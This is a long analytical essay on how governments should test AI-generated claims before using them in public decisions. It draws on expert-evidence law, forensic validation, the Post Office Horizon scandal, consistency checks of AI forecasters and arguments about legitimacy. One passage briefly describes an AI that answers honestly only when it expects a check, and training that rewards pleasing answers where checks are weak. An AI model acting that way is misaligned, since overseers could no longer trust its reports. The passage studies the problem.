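Judges who screen expert evidence need to understand the criteria they apply. For *Asking the Gatekeepers* (2001), Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 US state judges. Most supported the gatekeeping role, but only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about as few could explain what an error rate was. The judges understood peer review and general acceptance much better, and these criteria let a judge rely on what specialists think.

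The survey is 25 years old, and the researchers may have marked down some judges who understood the ideas but explained them badly. Still, ministers have no obvious advantage over judges in understanding these ideas. A rule for AI claims should therefore require figures that are hard to misread, such as the number of past answers a system got wrong and the total number it gave.

Courts had also admitted some forensic methods for decades without such figures. In 2016, President Obama's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed methods that compare features such as fingerprints and marks on bullets. It concluded that a method is valid only if examiners have been right often enough in tests on samples whose true source the researchers knew, and that long experience and agreement among practitioners could not substitute for those tests.

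By that standard, the council found bite-mark comparison far from valid. It accepted fingerprint comparison, but warned that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. For matching bullets to a particular gun, it found only one properly designed study and wanted more. The Department of Justice declined to adopt the council's recommendations on what evidence courts should admit.

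The council used upper limits on error rates because a small test can make the error rate look lower than it is. A system that answers 100 test questions without a mistake might still be wrong about 3% of the time, so a developer who reports "no errors in testing" should say how many tests there were. Popularity is no substitute for testing, because millions of people may use an AI system every day without anyone recording how often it is wrong.

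### Access to the source code

A defendant may also want to know how a program works. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), prosecutors in New Jersey relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a mixture of several people's DNA includes a suspect's. Corey Pickett's lawyers asked to examine its source code before the judge decided whether to admit the results. The developer, Cybergenetics, argued that the code was a trade secret and that validation studies had already shown that the program was reliable. It also said that reading the roughly 170,000 lines at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years.

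The appeals court granted the defence's experts access to the code under a confidentiality order. Reading it might help, since an expert who had examined the code of a different DNA program, used by New York City's laboratory, found that it discarded some data in a way its published description did not mention.

Reading the code helps much less with a modern AI model, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret one by one. An opponent would usually learn more from running the same version of the model with the same prompts, then changing one assumption at a time. Ontario's civil rules committee has proposed that parties disclose the AI system, its training methods and the prompts, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). Developers may resist disclosure. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools*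 (2026) notes that many of the best forensic tools are proprietary and that their makers are reluctant to reveal their methods. A public body has more power here than a defendant, because it can refuse to buy a system that outsiders cannot test.

### The Post Office and the presumption that computers work

Until 2000, English law required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished this requirement because it made routine evidence cumbersome to use. Courts then presumed that a computer had been working properly unless there was evidence that it had not, which shifted the burden to the defence.

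Over the same period, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed money missing from a branch, the Post Office often prosecuted the subpostmaster who ran it. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. One defendant, Seema Misra, was pregnant when a judge sent her to prison in 2010 over a supposed shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data.

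In 2019, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could make money appear to be missing, and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In 2024, Parliament passed an act that quashed most of the rest in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Ministry of Justice began consulting in January 2025 on whether to change the presumption.

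The presumption was not the only cause, since the Post Office also failed to disclose known faults. But the presumption required defendants to produce evidence of errors when the Post Office and Fujitsu had almost all the relevant records. A citizen who wants to challenge a ministry's AI system could easily be in the same position. The ministry should therefore have to show that the system works before relying on its output.

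### A draft rule for public decisions

A rule for AI claims could take its burden of proof from Rule 702, its notice requirement from the revised Rule 707 and its right of access from *Pickett*. It might say that a public body may give an AI-generated claim as a reason for a decision only if the body shows that the claim more likely than not meets five conditions:

1. The claim matters to the decision and is precise enough to be wrong.
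2. It rests on sufficient data, and the body has published the data, assumptions, model version, prompts and full log, or shown them to an independent reviewer if they are confidential.
3. Someone independent of the developer has checked the claim directly, or has tested the method on similar questions with known answers and reported how many answers were wrong.
4. Someone has confirmed that the system applied the method correctly in this case.
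5. Opponents have had 60 days to examine the material and run the system, and the body has answered their objections in writing.

The body would also have to state what it would have decided without any claim that failed.

The third condition gives two options because nobody needs to know how often the system is wrong about other things if a claim can be checked directly, as when a clerk can find a number in the register or a kernel accepts a proof. The packages of data and code that make an analysis reproducible would meet most of the second condition and help with the fourth.

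The table applies the rule to the invented speed-limit report, assuming that opponents have had their 60 days.

| Claim in the invented report | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are 600 urban road deaths a year | Admit | The official register confirms it |
| Deaths vary with the fourth power of mean speed | Admit only as a range | Respectable studies put the exponent anywhere between 2 and 4 |
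| Mean speed will fall to 42.5 km/h | Exclude for now | Nobody has tested the system's speed forecasts on other towns |
| Drivers and passengers will lose 60 million hours | Exclude for now | The figure depends on the speed forecast |
| Deaths fell in three pilot towns | Exclude until the report covers all ten | The data are true but not sufficient |
| Each death prevented costs under 7 million euros if the exponent is at least 2.7 and the other figures are right | Admit | Anyone can verify the arithmetic |
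| An hour is worth 10 euros | Outside the rule | The ministry must defend this as a value judgement |
| The ministry should cut the limit | Outside the rule | Ministers have to make this decision |

*Joiner* also gives a reason to ask whether the exponent of 4 applies to city streets. Suppose the studies behind it measured rural roads, where mean speeds fell from 100 to 90 km/h. Each study could be sound and still provide little evidence about streets where cars already average 45 km/h and many of the dead are pedestrians.

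Under this rule, the ministry could not tell the public that the lower limit would prevent 120 deaths a year. If it later tested the speed forecasts and they held up, it could say that the limit would prevent between 65 and 123 deaths a year, at a cost of between 4.9 and 9.3 million euros per death prevented. That range includes the 7 million euros the ministry would pay, so the admissible evidence would still not settle whether to lower the limit. Ministers could lower it anyway, but they would have to defend this without the figure of 120.

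### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Courts can rely on each side to attack the other's evidence, but a ministry's report may have no organised opponent, or only one that can't afford a statistician. Opposition can be uneven in court too. In a 2000 review of published decisions, the law professor Michael Risinger found that civil defendants usually succeeded when they challenged the reliability of plaintiffs' experts, while criminal defendants almost never succeeded against the prosecution's. A ministry that adopts the draft rule should therefore pay for a critic on important decisions, because otherwise nobody may open the files during the 60 days.

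Cross-examination also works differently for an AI system. The system takes no oath, and its explanation of an earlier answer may not describe how it produced that answer. But an opponent can ask it the same question a thousand times with small changes, which no human witness would tolerate. If the recommended speed limit changes when the prompt mentions that the minister cycles to work, the opponent has evidence of a bias that a barrister might never have exposed in a human expert.

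It is harder to decide what to do after a claim fails. If a judge excludes a plaintiff's only expert, the plaintiff usually loses, because the law places the risk of uncertainty on the plaintiff. A ministry has no such neutral default. If it excludes the evidence for a lower limit and keeps the old one, and the evidence was right, about 120 people a year will die unnecessarily.

The standard of "more likely than not" can also lead to bad policy. Suppose that repainting pedestrian crossings would cost 10 million euros and has a 40% chance of preventing 20 deaths. A claim that repainting works would fail the test. Yet the ministry could expect to prevent eight deaths at 1.25 million euros each, far less than it is willing to pay. The rule should therefore let the ministry act on a claim that repainting has a 40% chance of working, if it can justify that probability. Courts rarely need this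 option because they usually have to find a defendant either liable or not liable.

A ministry also cannot keep an excluded claim away from the people who will judge its decision. A judge can stop a jury from hearing about a lie-detector test, but newspapers may have printed the figure of 120 deaths before anyone checked it. In that case, excluding the figure only stops the ministry from using it as a reason. On the other hand, a court normally decides a case once, while a ministry can test the lower limit in a few towns and change its mind. It could reasonably accept weaker evidence for a pilot it can reverse than for a tunnel it cannot.

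Finally, an error rate from past cases may not apply to a new question. Suppose an independent tester gives the AI system 200 questions about road safety and it gets 10 wrong, an error rate of 5%. Of these questions, 190 ask for published figures, and the system gets four of them wrong. The other ten ask about the effects of a policy, as the ministry's question does, and the system gets six of them wrong. Its error rate on that kind of question is 60%, although ten questions are too few for a precise estimate.

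Under the revised Rule 707, judges would consider whether anyone had validated a system in circumstances similar enough to those of the case. This is easier for DNA software than for a system that predicts the effects of policies, because a laboratory can mix samples from known people in the same proportions as the evidence. Researchers can't create countries that differ only in their speed limits, so testers have to use policies whose effects have already been measured, and these are likely to be the ones that were easiest to measure. The more unusual the ministry's question is, the less a good score on such a test should reassure the ministry.

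## Handling questions for which no adequate check exists

For some public questions, nobody can find a past case with a known answer. In *Science and trans-science*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg (1972) called such questions trans-scientific, meaning that people can state them in the language of science but science can't answer them.

### Six obstacles to checking

The simplest obstacle is time. A dam or a large bridge may stand for 100 years. Weinberg points out that even if engineers built a full-scale prototype, it would make little sense to wait for its weaknesses to appear before building the next one. Engineers can still test the steel and concrete, and they usually make the structure stronger than their calculations require.

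Some predictions can't be checked because they concern the outcome of a choice nobody made. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy had to guess how the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would behave. Historians can check what Khrushchev did after Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, but not what he would have done after an air strike. Ordinary decisions can have the same problem. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) note that once a judge jails a suspect, nobody can verify a prediction that he would have reoffended if released.

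The necessary experiment may also be too large to run. In the experiments that Weinberg describes, 30 roentgens of X-rays doubled the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly dose that regulators accepted at the time, would raise the rate by 0.5%. Detecting a rise that small with 95% confidence would take about 8 billion mice. Other experiments, such as deliberately irradiating children, would be feasible but unethical. In both cases, researchers can check what high doses do to animals and then argue about how to extrapolate.

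People may also disagree about what a central word means. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, was unfair to black people. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black people as higher-risk about twice as often as white people. The developer replied that the program was fair because a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Anyone with the data could check both claims. But if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be fair in both senses, and no data can show which sense matters more.

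An answer can change what it describes. In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from Northern Rock, a British bank, after news broke that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. A forecast that a bank will fail or survive can come true because savers believe it. An auditor can check how much cash the bank holds, but whether the forecast comes true also depends on who hears it.

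Finally, the answer may depend on values. Weinberg gives the example of a supersonic airliner that the United States had considered building. He thought scientists could settle whether more sunlight causes skin cancer, and could partly settle whether the aircraft's exhaust would damage the ozone layer, but whether to build it depended on what else people wanted to spend the money on. Likewise, in the invented speed-limit case, confirming that the lower limit would cost 5 million euros per death prevented would not settle whether to adopt it. A ministry willing to pay 7 million should adopt it, but one willing to pay only 3 million should not. Economists can measure how much extra people pay for safer cars, but ministers must still decide whether public policy should follow those choices.

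Some of these obstacles are temporary. A letter to the journal *Minerva*, also titled *Science and Trans-Science*, criticized Weinberg for mixing questions that science can never answer with ones it can't answer yet. The distinction matters because a ministry should wait for a better instrument only if such an instrument could answer the question.

### Why more research may not help

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, were more pessimistic than Weinberg. They called the problems of social planning "wicked" and argued that policies for them cannot be meaningfully correct or false. One reason is that a wicked problem has no definite formulation, since the information a planner needs depends on the solution she has in mind. In the invented case, an official considering speed limits will collect data on speeds, while one considering better buses will ask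 where people travel. A wicked problem also has no stopping rule, so the planner can't tell when she has finished.

Critics have complained that Rittel and Webber's ten criteria overlap. Nautilus Institute's *Ten Criteria for Wicked Problems* defends keeping all ten because each reflects a particular frustration planners face, but it considers the lack of a definite formulation something that can be addressed. A more serious danger is that officials will use the label "wicked problem" to excuse false statements. There may be no correct policy on crime, but a claim that burglaries fell by 10% is either true or false.

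Sarewitz (2004) argues in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that commissioning more research, the natural response when a question has no adequate check, can prolong the dispute. On subjects from climate change to nuclear waste, large research programmes intended to settle political arguments have often coincided with more controversy. He attributes this to the complexity of nature, which allows different disciplines to produce sound facts that suit different values. Each side then cites the facts that support its position, so the dispute can continue without anyone cheating.

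Sarewitz compares these disputes with the 2000 US presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush led Al Gore by 537 votes out of almost six million. More than 175,000 ballots appeared to show either no vote or too many. An unofficial recount sponsored by the *Miami Herald* found that either man could have won, depending on which marks counted as votes. A risk-limiting audit could not have settled the result, because it requires agreement on how to read a ballot. The dispute ended after 36 days with a Supreme Court decision, and most people accepted the new president. Sarewitz doubts that a team of experts could have ended it as quickly or with as much legitimacy. He concludes that politicians should bring disputes about values into the open and settle them before they expect science to help.

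Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, agree with the original paper that facts alone cannot settle such disputes. But they object to its suggestion that scientific debate go quiet while people argue openly about politics. They think this restores the sharp division between facts and values that the paper had criticised, and would prefer scientists to discuss the assumptions behind their own work in public.

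The pattern Sarewitz describes may also arise simply because governments tend to fund research on subjects that people already dispute. Technical work can sometimes make an unanswerable question less important. Scientists could not settle whether the radiation permitted from nuclear plants was harmful, but engineers learned to build reactors that emitted at most a hundredth of that amount. Weinberg thought this resolved the controversy over the standards. A ministry can similarly look for an option that would be acceptable whichever answer is right.

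AI systems make Sarewitz's warning more relevant because they can easily supply each side with competent analyses. If neither side can name a result that would change its mind, another analysis will probably give them more to argue about.

### Looking for contradictions

A checker who can't find out the right answer can still run a consistency check by asking several related questions and seeing whether the answers contradict each other. If they do, at least one is wrong.

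Fluri and colleagues tested the consistency of Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in some cases, doing so changed the program's estimate of a player's winning chances by up to 69%. A beginner could see that the program had made a mistake without knowing which estimate was wrong. Such failures were rare in random positions, with the evaluation changing by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, in only 0.6% of 200,000. But a search for the program's weaknesses found up to nine times as many of the larger failures as random sampling did.

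The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 the criminal records of 1,560 suspects and asked whether to grant bail. In 78 cases, it refused bail but granted it when they made the suspect's record worse. An evaluator can see that something is wrong without knowing the right bail decision.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) investigated whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. Suppose a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election. A trader could sell the forecaster two tickets for 60 cents each, one paying $1 if the Democrats win and the other paying $1 if the Republicans do. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so the forecaster loses at least 20 cents whoever wins. Paleka and colleagues used guaranteed losses like this to score how inconsistent AI forecasters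 were.

They then compared these scores with the forecasters' errors on questions whose answers had since become known. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that more consistent forecasters were also more accurate, and a correlation near 0 means that consistency had little relation to accuracy.

| Consistency rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions based on news articles |
|---|---|---|
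| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Rewording a question does not change the answer | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| The chance that A and B both happen is compatible with their separate chances | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B if A happens, equals the chance of both | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The rule about conditional chances was much more informative than the rule about opposites, which correlated negatively with accuracy on the news questions. The researchers tested only a limited set of models, all now outdated. Part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy arises because better models tend to do better on both. The researchers have published 3,000 checks on questions about events up to 2028, so people can compare forecasters years before the outcomes are known.

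But a forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. One that answers 50% to every question never breaks the rules on opposites and rewording. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a forecaster's answers to satisfy particular rules, it broke those rules less often but did not become reliably more accurate. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, which reduced the share of serious contradictions between opposites from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share for reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. An official should therefore invent some rules of her own.

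In the invented speed-limit case, she could ask how many deaths the ministry would prevent by cutting the limit from 50 to 40 km/h, from 40 to 30, and from 50 to 30. If the system answers 70, 80 and 120, it has contradicted itself, because the first two numbers should add up to the third. However, a system that always used an exponent of 4 would pass this check even if the true exponent were 2.

### Agreement, early signs and borrowed track records

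The official could also put the question to several AI systems. Suppose three systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and all three agree. If their errors are independent, the chance that they are right is

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93

If several AI models are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, an answer they all agree on is still 70% likely to be right. Researchers have found many shared errors on questions with known answers, but nobody can measure them on a question that can't be checked. Models with different designs can still make similar errors. Fluri and colleagues note that GPT-3.5 made contradictory bail decisions much like those that other researchers had found in far simpler models.

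Agreement between systems shows that the answer is not peculiar to one system, but disagreement is often more useful because it proves that at least one system is wrong and gives the official something specific to investigate.

For a claim about the distant future, an evaluator can ask what should happen sooner if the claim is right. Suppose an AI system claims that a school reform will raise pupils' earnings in thirty years by keeping them in class. Attendance should then rise this year. If it doesn't, the explanation is probably wrong. Even if it does, the later steps remain untested, and some schools may have started marking absent pupils as present.

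Medicine has a well-known example of a misleading early sign. People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors expected drugs that suppressed these heartbeats to save lives. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, patients whose irregular heartbeats had been suppressed by the drugs died more often on the drugs than on a placebo.

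Another substitute is to test a method on questions with known answers and then use it where there are none. The mouse experiments show how far this can go wrong. A dose of 0.15 roentgens is 1/200 of the 30 roentgens that double the mutation rate. If the effect is proportional to the dose, mutations rise by 0.5%. If it varies with the square of the dose, as Weinberg thought indirect evidence suggested, they rise by only 0.0025%. Both formulas agree at 30 roentgens, so a method can be accurate there and still be wrong by a factor of 200 at the dose that matters.

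Engineers face a similar problem when they estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident from the failure rates of tested components. Weinberg gives one in ten million per reactor per year as an example. At that rate, 1,000 reactors would have one accident every 10,000 years on average, so nobody can check the estimate directly. Even excellent component tests cannot prove that the engineers have thought of every way a reactor can fail.

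### When people can only think it through

In an essay on automating research into AI alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith classifies research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they look at a clear score, such as how well a model predicts text. In "normal science", they run experiments and test predictions, often using mathematics. In "conceptual research", which includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, they can only think about an argument and discuss it.

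Carlsmith considers the human record of judging conceptual research fairly weak because disagreements last so long. But he thinks people have made progress in philosophy and ethics, and finds AI systems already decent at philosophy. Some conceptual questions become testable, as several ideas about AI deception did once more capable systems existed. But a ministry may have to decide before a question becomes testable. In the invented case, the ministry can count deaths and estimate the exponent, but it can only argue about whether city streets should serve drivers or residents first.

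When people can't check an answer directly, they can study the system that produced it. Carlsmith proposes testing how AI systems behave on questions where checks are strong, examining their internal workings, and using both to predict their behaviour where checks are weak. A system that intended to deceive people could defeat the behavioural tests by answering honestly whenever it expected a check. A system without that intention could also pass the tests and still be unreliable elsewhere, if training had rewarded it for correct answers on questions people could check and for pleasing answers on the rest.

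Forethought calls this second problem "epistemic misalignment" and warns of powerful tools leading people away from the truth without anyone noticing. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people optimise for it.

Forethought expects most tools to become fairly useful before the lack of an adequate check matters, because the underlying AI models already make generally sensible judgements. The danger comes when developers push a tool much further without a good way to assess its quality. For example, people might rely on a persuasive but mistaken theory of consciousness and mistreat AI systems that can suffer, or give enormous resources to systems that feel nothing. If one AI system judges another, the judge also needs checking, and its subtle errors could grow worse at each step. Forethought recommends more research but says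 it has no clear picture of the solution.

### The drift towards what can be checked

Better checks could also distort public debate. A journalist can quickly verify the number of road deaths, but can't easily verify whether a lower speed limit would make elderly people less afraid to cross the street. Debate may therefore concentrate on deaths, even if many residents care more about fear. A rule that lets ministries cite only claims that have passed a check would strengthen this tendency. So would AI development, if systems improve fastest on tasks with clear scores.

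This drift is plausible but not inevitable. Weinberg described almost the opposite in American nuclear power, where public debate dwelt on accidents whose probability was too low to measure, and engineers added one safety system after another. He thought the debate made some accidents seem more plausible than they were, but he considered the added emphasis on safety an advantage. His account suggests that frightening possibilities can hold people's attention even when no one can check them. Debate is more likely to neglect undramatic effects, such as a busy road's effect on whether neighbours still talk to each other.

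The ministry can reduce the risk by requiring the answer to report effects that nobody can measure. Each effect should stay in the final summary, even if its entry is "unknown", because readers tend to treat a missing effect as zero. For some effects, the best available evidence will be what residents say, in line with the saying Weinberg cites that a person whose shoe pinches can tell the shoemaker something.

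### What to write about the unchecked part

Weinberg thought that scientists in these disputes have a crucial duty to make clear where science ends, but that experts with a position to protect find this difficult. In the dispute over low doses of radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that nobody could settle the question. An AI system can make the opposite mistake by attaching the same warning about uncertainty to every answer, so that readers can't tell which claims are unchecked.

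An honest report should name each important claim that nobody could check and give the reason. It should describe any substitute the ministry used and how a wrong answer could have passed it. It should also say when a real check might become possible, and how the recommendation would change under each plausible answer. In the invented case, assuming that the speed forecast has held up, the official might write:

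> Preventing a death would cost between 4.9 and 9.3 million euros, depending on the exponent. We could not check whether quieter streets will persuade more families to stay in the cities, because the effect would take about twenty years to appear. Three AI systems predict that they will, but all three may be relying on the same studies. We left this effect out of the cost, though it may not be zero. The next census will give a first indication. If ministers would pay more than 9.3 million euros to prevent a death, these figures support the lower limit. If they would pay less than 4.9 million, only benefits outside our calculation could justify the lower limit. Between those amounts, the answer depends on the exponent. Ministers decide how much to pay, and we have not asked an AI system to decide for them.

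This paragraph belongs in the summary, beside the recommendation, because ministers may never read a caveat on page 90.

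## Making public decisions on conclusions that are verified but not understood

A government can also face the opposite difficulty, in which a conclusion has passed every available check but nobody can explain why it is true. Mathematics has a similar case in the four color theorem, whose computer-verified proof works through hundreds of cases without giving a simple reason why the theorem is true. Accepting that theorem imposes nothing on the public. It is harder to say whether a government may raise the retirement age because of a conclusion that nobody can explain.

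### Correct, explained and open to challenge

Some people who object to a decision of this kind want the conclusion to be correct. Others want officials to give reasons for it, or want to challenge it before someone who has the power to change it.

A decision can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A tax office that calculates a bill correctly but can't say how has met only the demand for correctness. An official who explains a refusal based on the wrong income figure has given reasons for a wrong decision. A citizen can sometimes contest a decision without being given an explanation, for example by producing a payslip that shows she earned less than the tax office assumed.

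It also matters which part of a conclusion people don't understand. They may understand a statement without being able to follow its formal proof. With a neural network that has predicted thousands of past cases correctly, they may know what it predicts about a new case but not which facts about the case led to the prediction.

### Why being right may not be enough

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls argued that when citizens use political power over one another, they should rely on reasons that all of them could reasonably accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. This standard, which he called public reason, allows appeals to common sense and the uncontroversial conclusions of science, but not to elaborate economic theories that are in dispute. A conclusion that is verified but not understood looks like uncontroversial science if nobody disputes the check, but an official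 who cites it can't show a citizen how it follows from anything she already believes. Rawls applied the standard mainly to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, so it would not normally cover a decision such as setting a bus timetable.

David Estlund argues that being right does not give someone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he replies to people who claim power because they know best, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that a patient's diet will shorten his life still has no right to confiscate his food. Knowledge still matters in Estlund's theory, where democratic decisions have authority partly because democratic procedures tend to do better than chance. But he thinks reasonable people can disagree about who the experts are, so nobody may rule simply by claiming to be one. Formal verification weakens this point, because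 people who disagree about experts can run the same checking program. His main objection remains, because a proof that a pension rule balances the books does not show that anyone has the right to impose it.

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) applies similar concerns to rule by algorithm. He argues that a decision procedure is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand it. Some algorithms fail this test because their owners keep them secret, and others because people cannot follow how they work. Danaher concentrates on the second problem, which disclosure alone would not solve. Governments could resist such systems but might then lose the better decisions that the systems make possible. They could also give people tools for following the algorithms, but he doubts this would be enough.

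Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that citizens can't see themselves as governing themselves if they defer blindly, meaning that they obey decisions they have no control over, even excellent ones. She adds that many policies work only if citizens do their part, so even a good decision may fail if the government leaves them unconvinced. Her argument is weaker when citizens keep some control. Someone who knows that the opposition has rerun the check, and who can vote the government out, is not deferring blindly.

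Two more recent papers address who should receive an explanation. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), bases the right on people's interest in advocating for themselves. If an office refuses a jobseeker a training grant, she needs to know whether to finish a certificate, correct her file or complain. She could not learn this from proof that the office calculated her score correctly. Seth Lazar, in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, because its members must be able to judge whether officials are using power legitimately. A public record of checks would help them do this by showing which system the office used and who tested it, but it would not show why the office should favour one kind of applicant over another.

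### Acting without an explanation

People already rely on some things that no expert understands. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but John Vane didn't discover how it works until 1971. US regulators approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. In 2019, Alex John London used such examples to argue that accuracy in careful tests can be a better reason to trust medical AI than an explanation. Many convincing medical explanations have been wrong, such as the one for giving people drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack.

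However, a citizen cannot refuse a pension law the way a patient can refuse lithium, so the comparison is a better argument for believing a verified conclusion than for imposing it on everyone. But governments have sometimes acted on evidence without an accepted explanation. In 1854, parish officials in London removed the handle of the Broad Street water pump after John Snow showed them that cholera deaths clustered around it, although most doctors rejected his theory of how the disease spread. Removing the handle was inexpensive, and officials later put it back.

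The political philosopher Thomas Christiano (not the AI researcher Paul Christiano) offers a more general defence. He proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose the aims of policy, and experts and officials work out the means. Citizens don't have to understand the means, but they need some assurance that experts are pursuing those aims. He thinks this assurance can come from competition between experts, and from politicians and others who know enough to question the experts.

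A verified conclusion could fit this division well. Citizens usually have to take an expert's word that a policy is the best way to reach their aim. If a program can prove that it is, they have better assurance than most experts could give.

The difficulty is that a choice of means can contain a choice of values. Suppose that the people of an invented city ask for shorter bus journeys. An AI system finds a timetable that saves two minutes a day for each of 9,000 passengers and adds 25 minutes for each of 300 who live on a hill. In total, passengers save

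9,000 × 2 − 300 × 25 = 10,500 minutes a day

But someone may think that each minute of a long delay should count three times as much as a minute saved. The result is then

9,000 × 2 − 300 × 25 × 3 = −4,500 minutes a day

Anyone can verify both sums, but choosing between them means deciding how much a few people may lose so that many can gain a little. The citizens didn't decide that when they asked for shorter journeys.

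Thomas Christiano's division of labor can still work if someone finds the choice and returns it to the citizens. This is possible when the system solves a precisely stated problem. The steps of a valid proof only show that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions, so any value judgement must be in those or in the statement being proved. Unless this material runs to thousands of lines, an official who can't follow the proof can still read it and find the weight given to long delays.

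The division doesn't work for a score that nobody can explain. Suppose a neural network chooses which families social workers should visit, and it learned from past visits that were mostly in poor neighbourhoods. It may have learned to treat poverty as a sign of danger, though this wouldn't appear in any definition or assumption. It may still pass a test that compares its predictions with records from those same visits. Officials would then be applying a value judgement that they didn't choose and can't find.

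### How citizens regard decisions made with AI

Surveys suggest that people like the benefits of AI in government but dislike losing control. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) showed descriptions of tax administration, welfare approvals and bail decisions to 1,198 people in the UK. Some descriptions had people doing the work, while others had AI doing it and described the benefits. Some of the AI descriptions also included a warning that the government might become dependent on AI, that people might not be able to challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

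Without a warning, AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, but it also increased people's sense of lost control by 0.36 points. With any of the three warnings, trust fell below its level for human officials, and the sense of lost control rose from 4.14 to about 5.4. Between 66% and 71% of those who read a warning wanted the government to use less AI. The descriptions were hypothetical, and none focused on the faults of human officials, who can also be hard to challenge. The experiment shows that people worry about these risks once someone mentions them, but not that they would prefer human officials after equally strong warnings about both.

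A German experiment found much less resistance to AI that only advises. In the summer of 2022, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026, *With AI through the energy crisis?*) asked 1,205 people about choosing sites for wind farms. Either an AI system or a citizens' council proposed the sites, and a public authority always made the final decision. Participants thought citizens had slightly less say in the AI version, but the researchers detected no difference in ratings of the fairness of the process or its results. Some of the difference in perceived say may come from losing the council rather than from adding AI. Even so, the result fits earlier studies the paper cites, in which people preferred decisions shared between humans and AI to decisions by AI alone.

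Publishing a successful check may not persuade people who already distrust AI. Two experiments in *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* found that Germans' existing attitudes to AI affected how they interpreted evidence of its performance. However, King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* concludes that attitudes are neither fixed nor divided along party lines. It describes a field experiment in which learning about risks such as racial bias reduced support for AI.

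People who disagree with a public decision may find other citizens' reasons more persuasive than technical evidence. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewer asks people about their experiences with a policy issue and a display shows these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. In a small experiment with 181 participants, all of whom faced decisions that went against their preferences, using the display made them see the decisions as more legitimate. But an unfair procedure can be popular, so none of these surveys can settle the philosophers' question.

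### Where courts and laws have drawn the line

Voters in 39 districts used voting computers in Germany's 2005 federal election, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2009). The machines recorded votes electronically and printed only a summary of the results. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009* (2009) held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without expert knowledge. The court had no evidence that the machines had miscounted, and it let the result stand. But it found the procedure unconstitutional because voters could not check the count themselves, even though the count was probably correct.

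The court derived this rule from the public nature of elections and allowed exceptions where other constitutional interests justify them. A pension formula that only experts can check would therefore not automatically be unlawful. It makes sense to be stricter about elections because citizens use them to remove governments that make bad decisions on other matters. A paper-ballot audit can meet such a standard because ordinary voters can read the ballots.

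Dutch authorities used a system called SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) to combine personal data and identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). According to Human Rights Watch (2020), the government had refused to explain how the risk model worked, which made it almost impossible for people under suspicion to challenge decisions. The government did not appeal the ruling, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants.

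Bouter (2020), a critic who considers the victory a sham, translates the court's conclusion as "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". SyRI's operators could have disclosed more but chose not to, so the ruling doesn't settle what should happen when a government publishes everything and nobody can explain the result even then.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when someone uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If that person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision.

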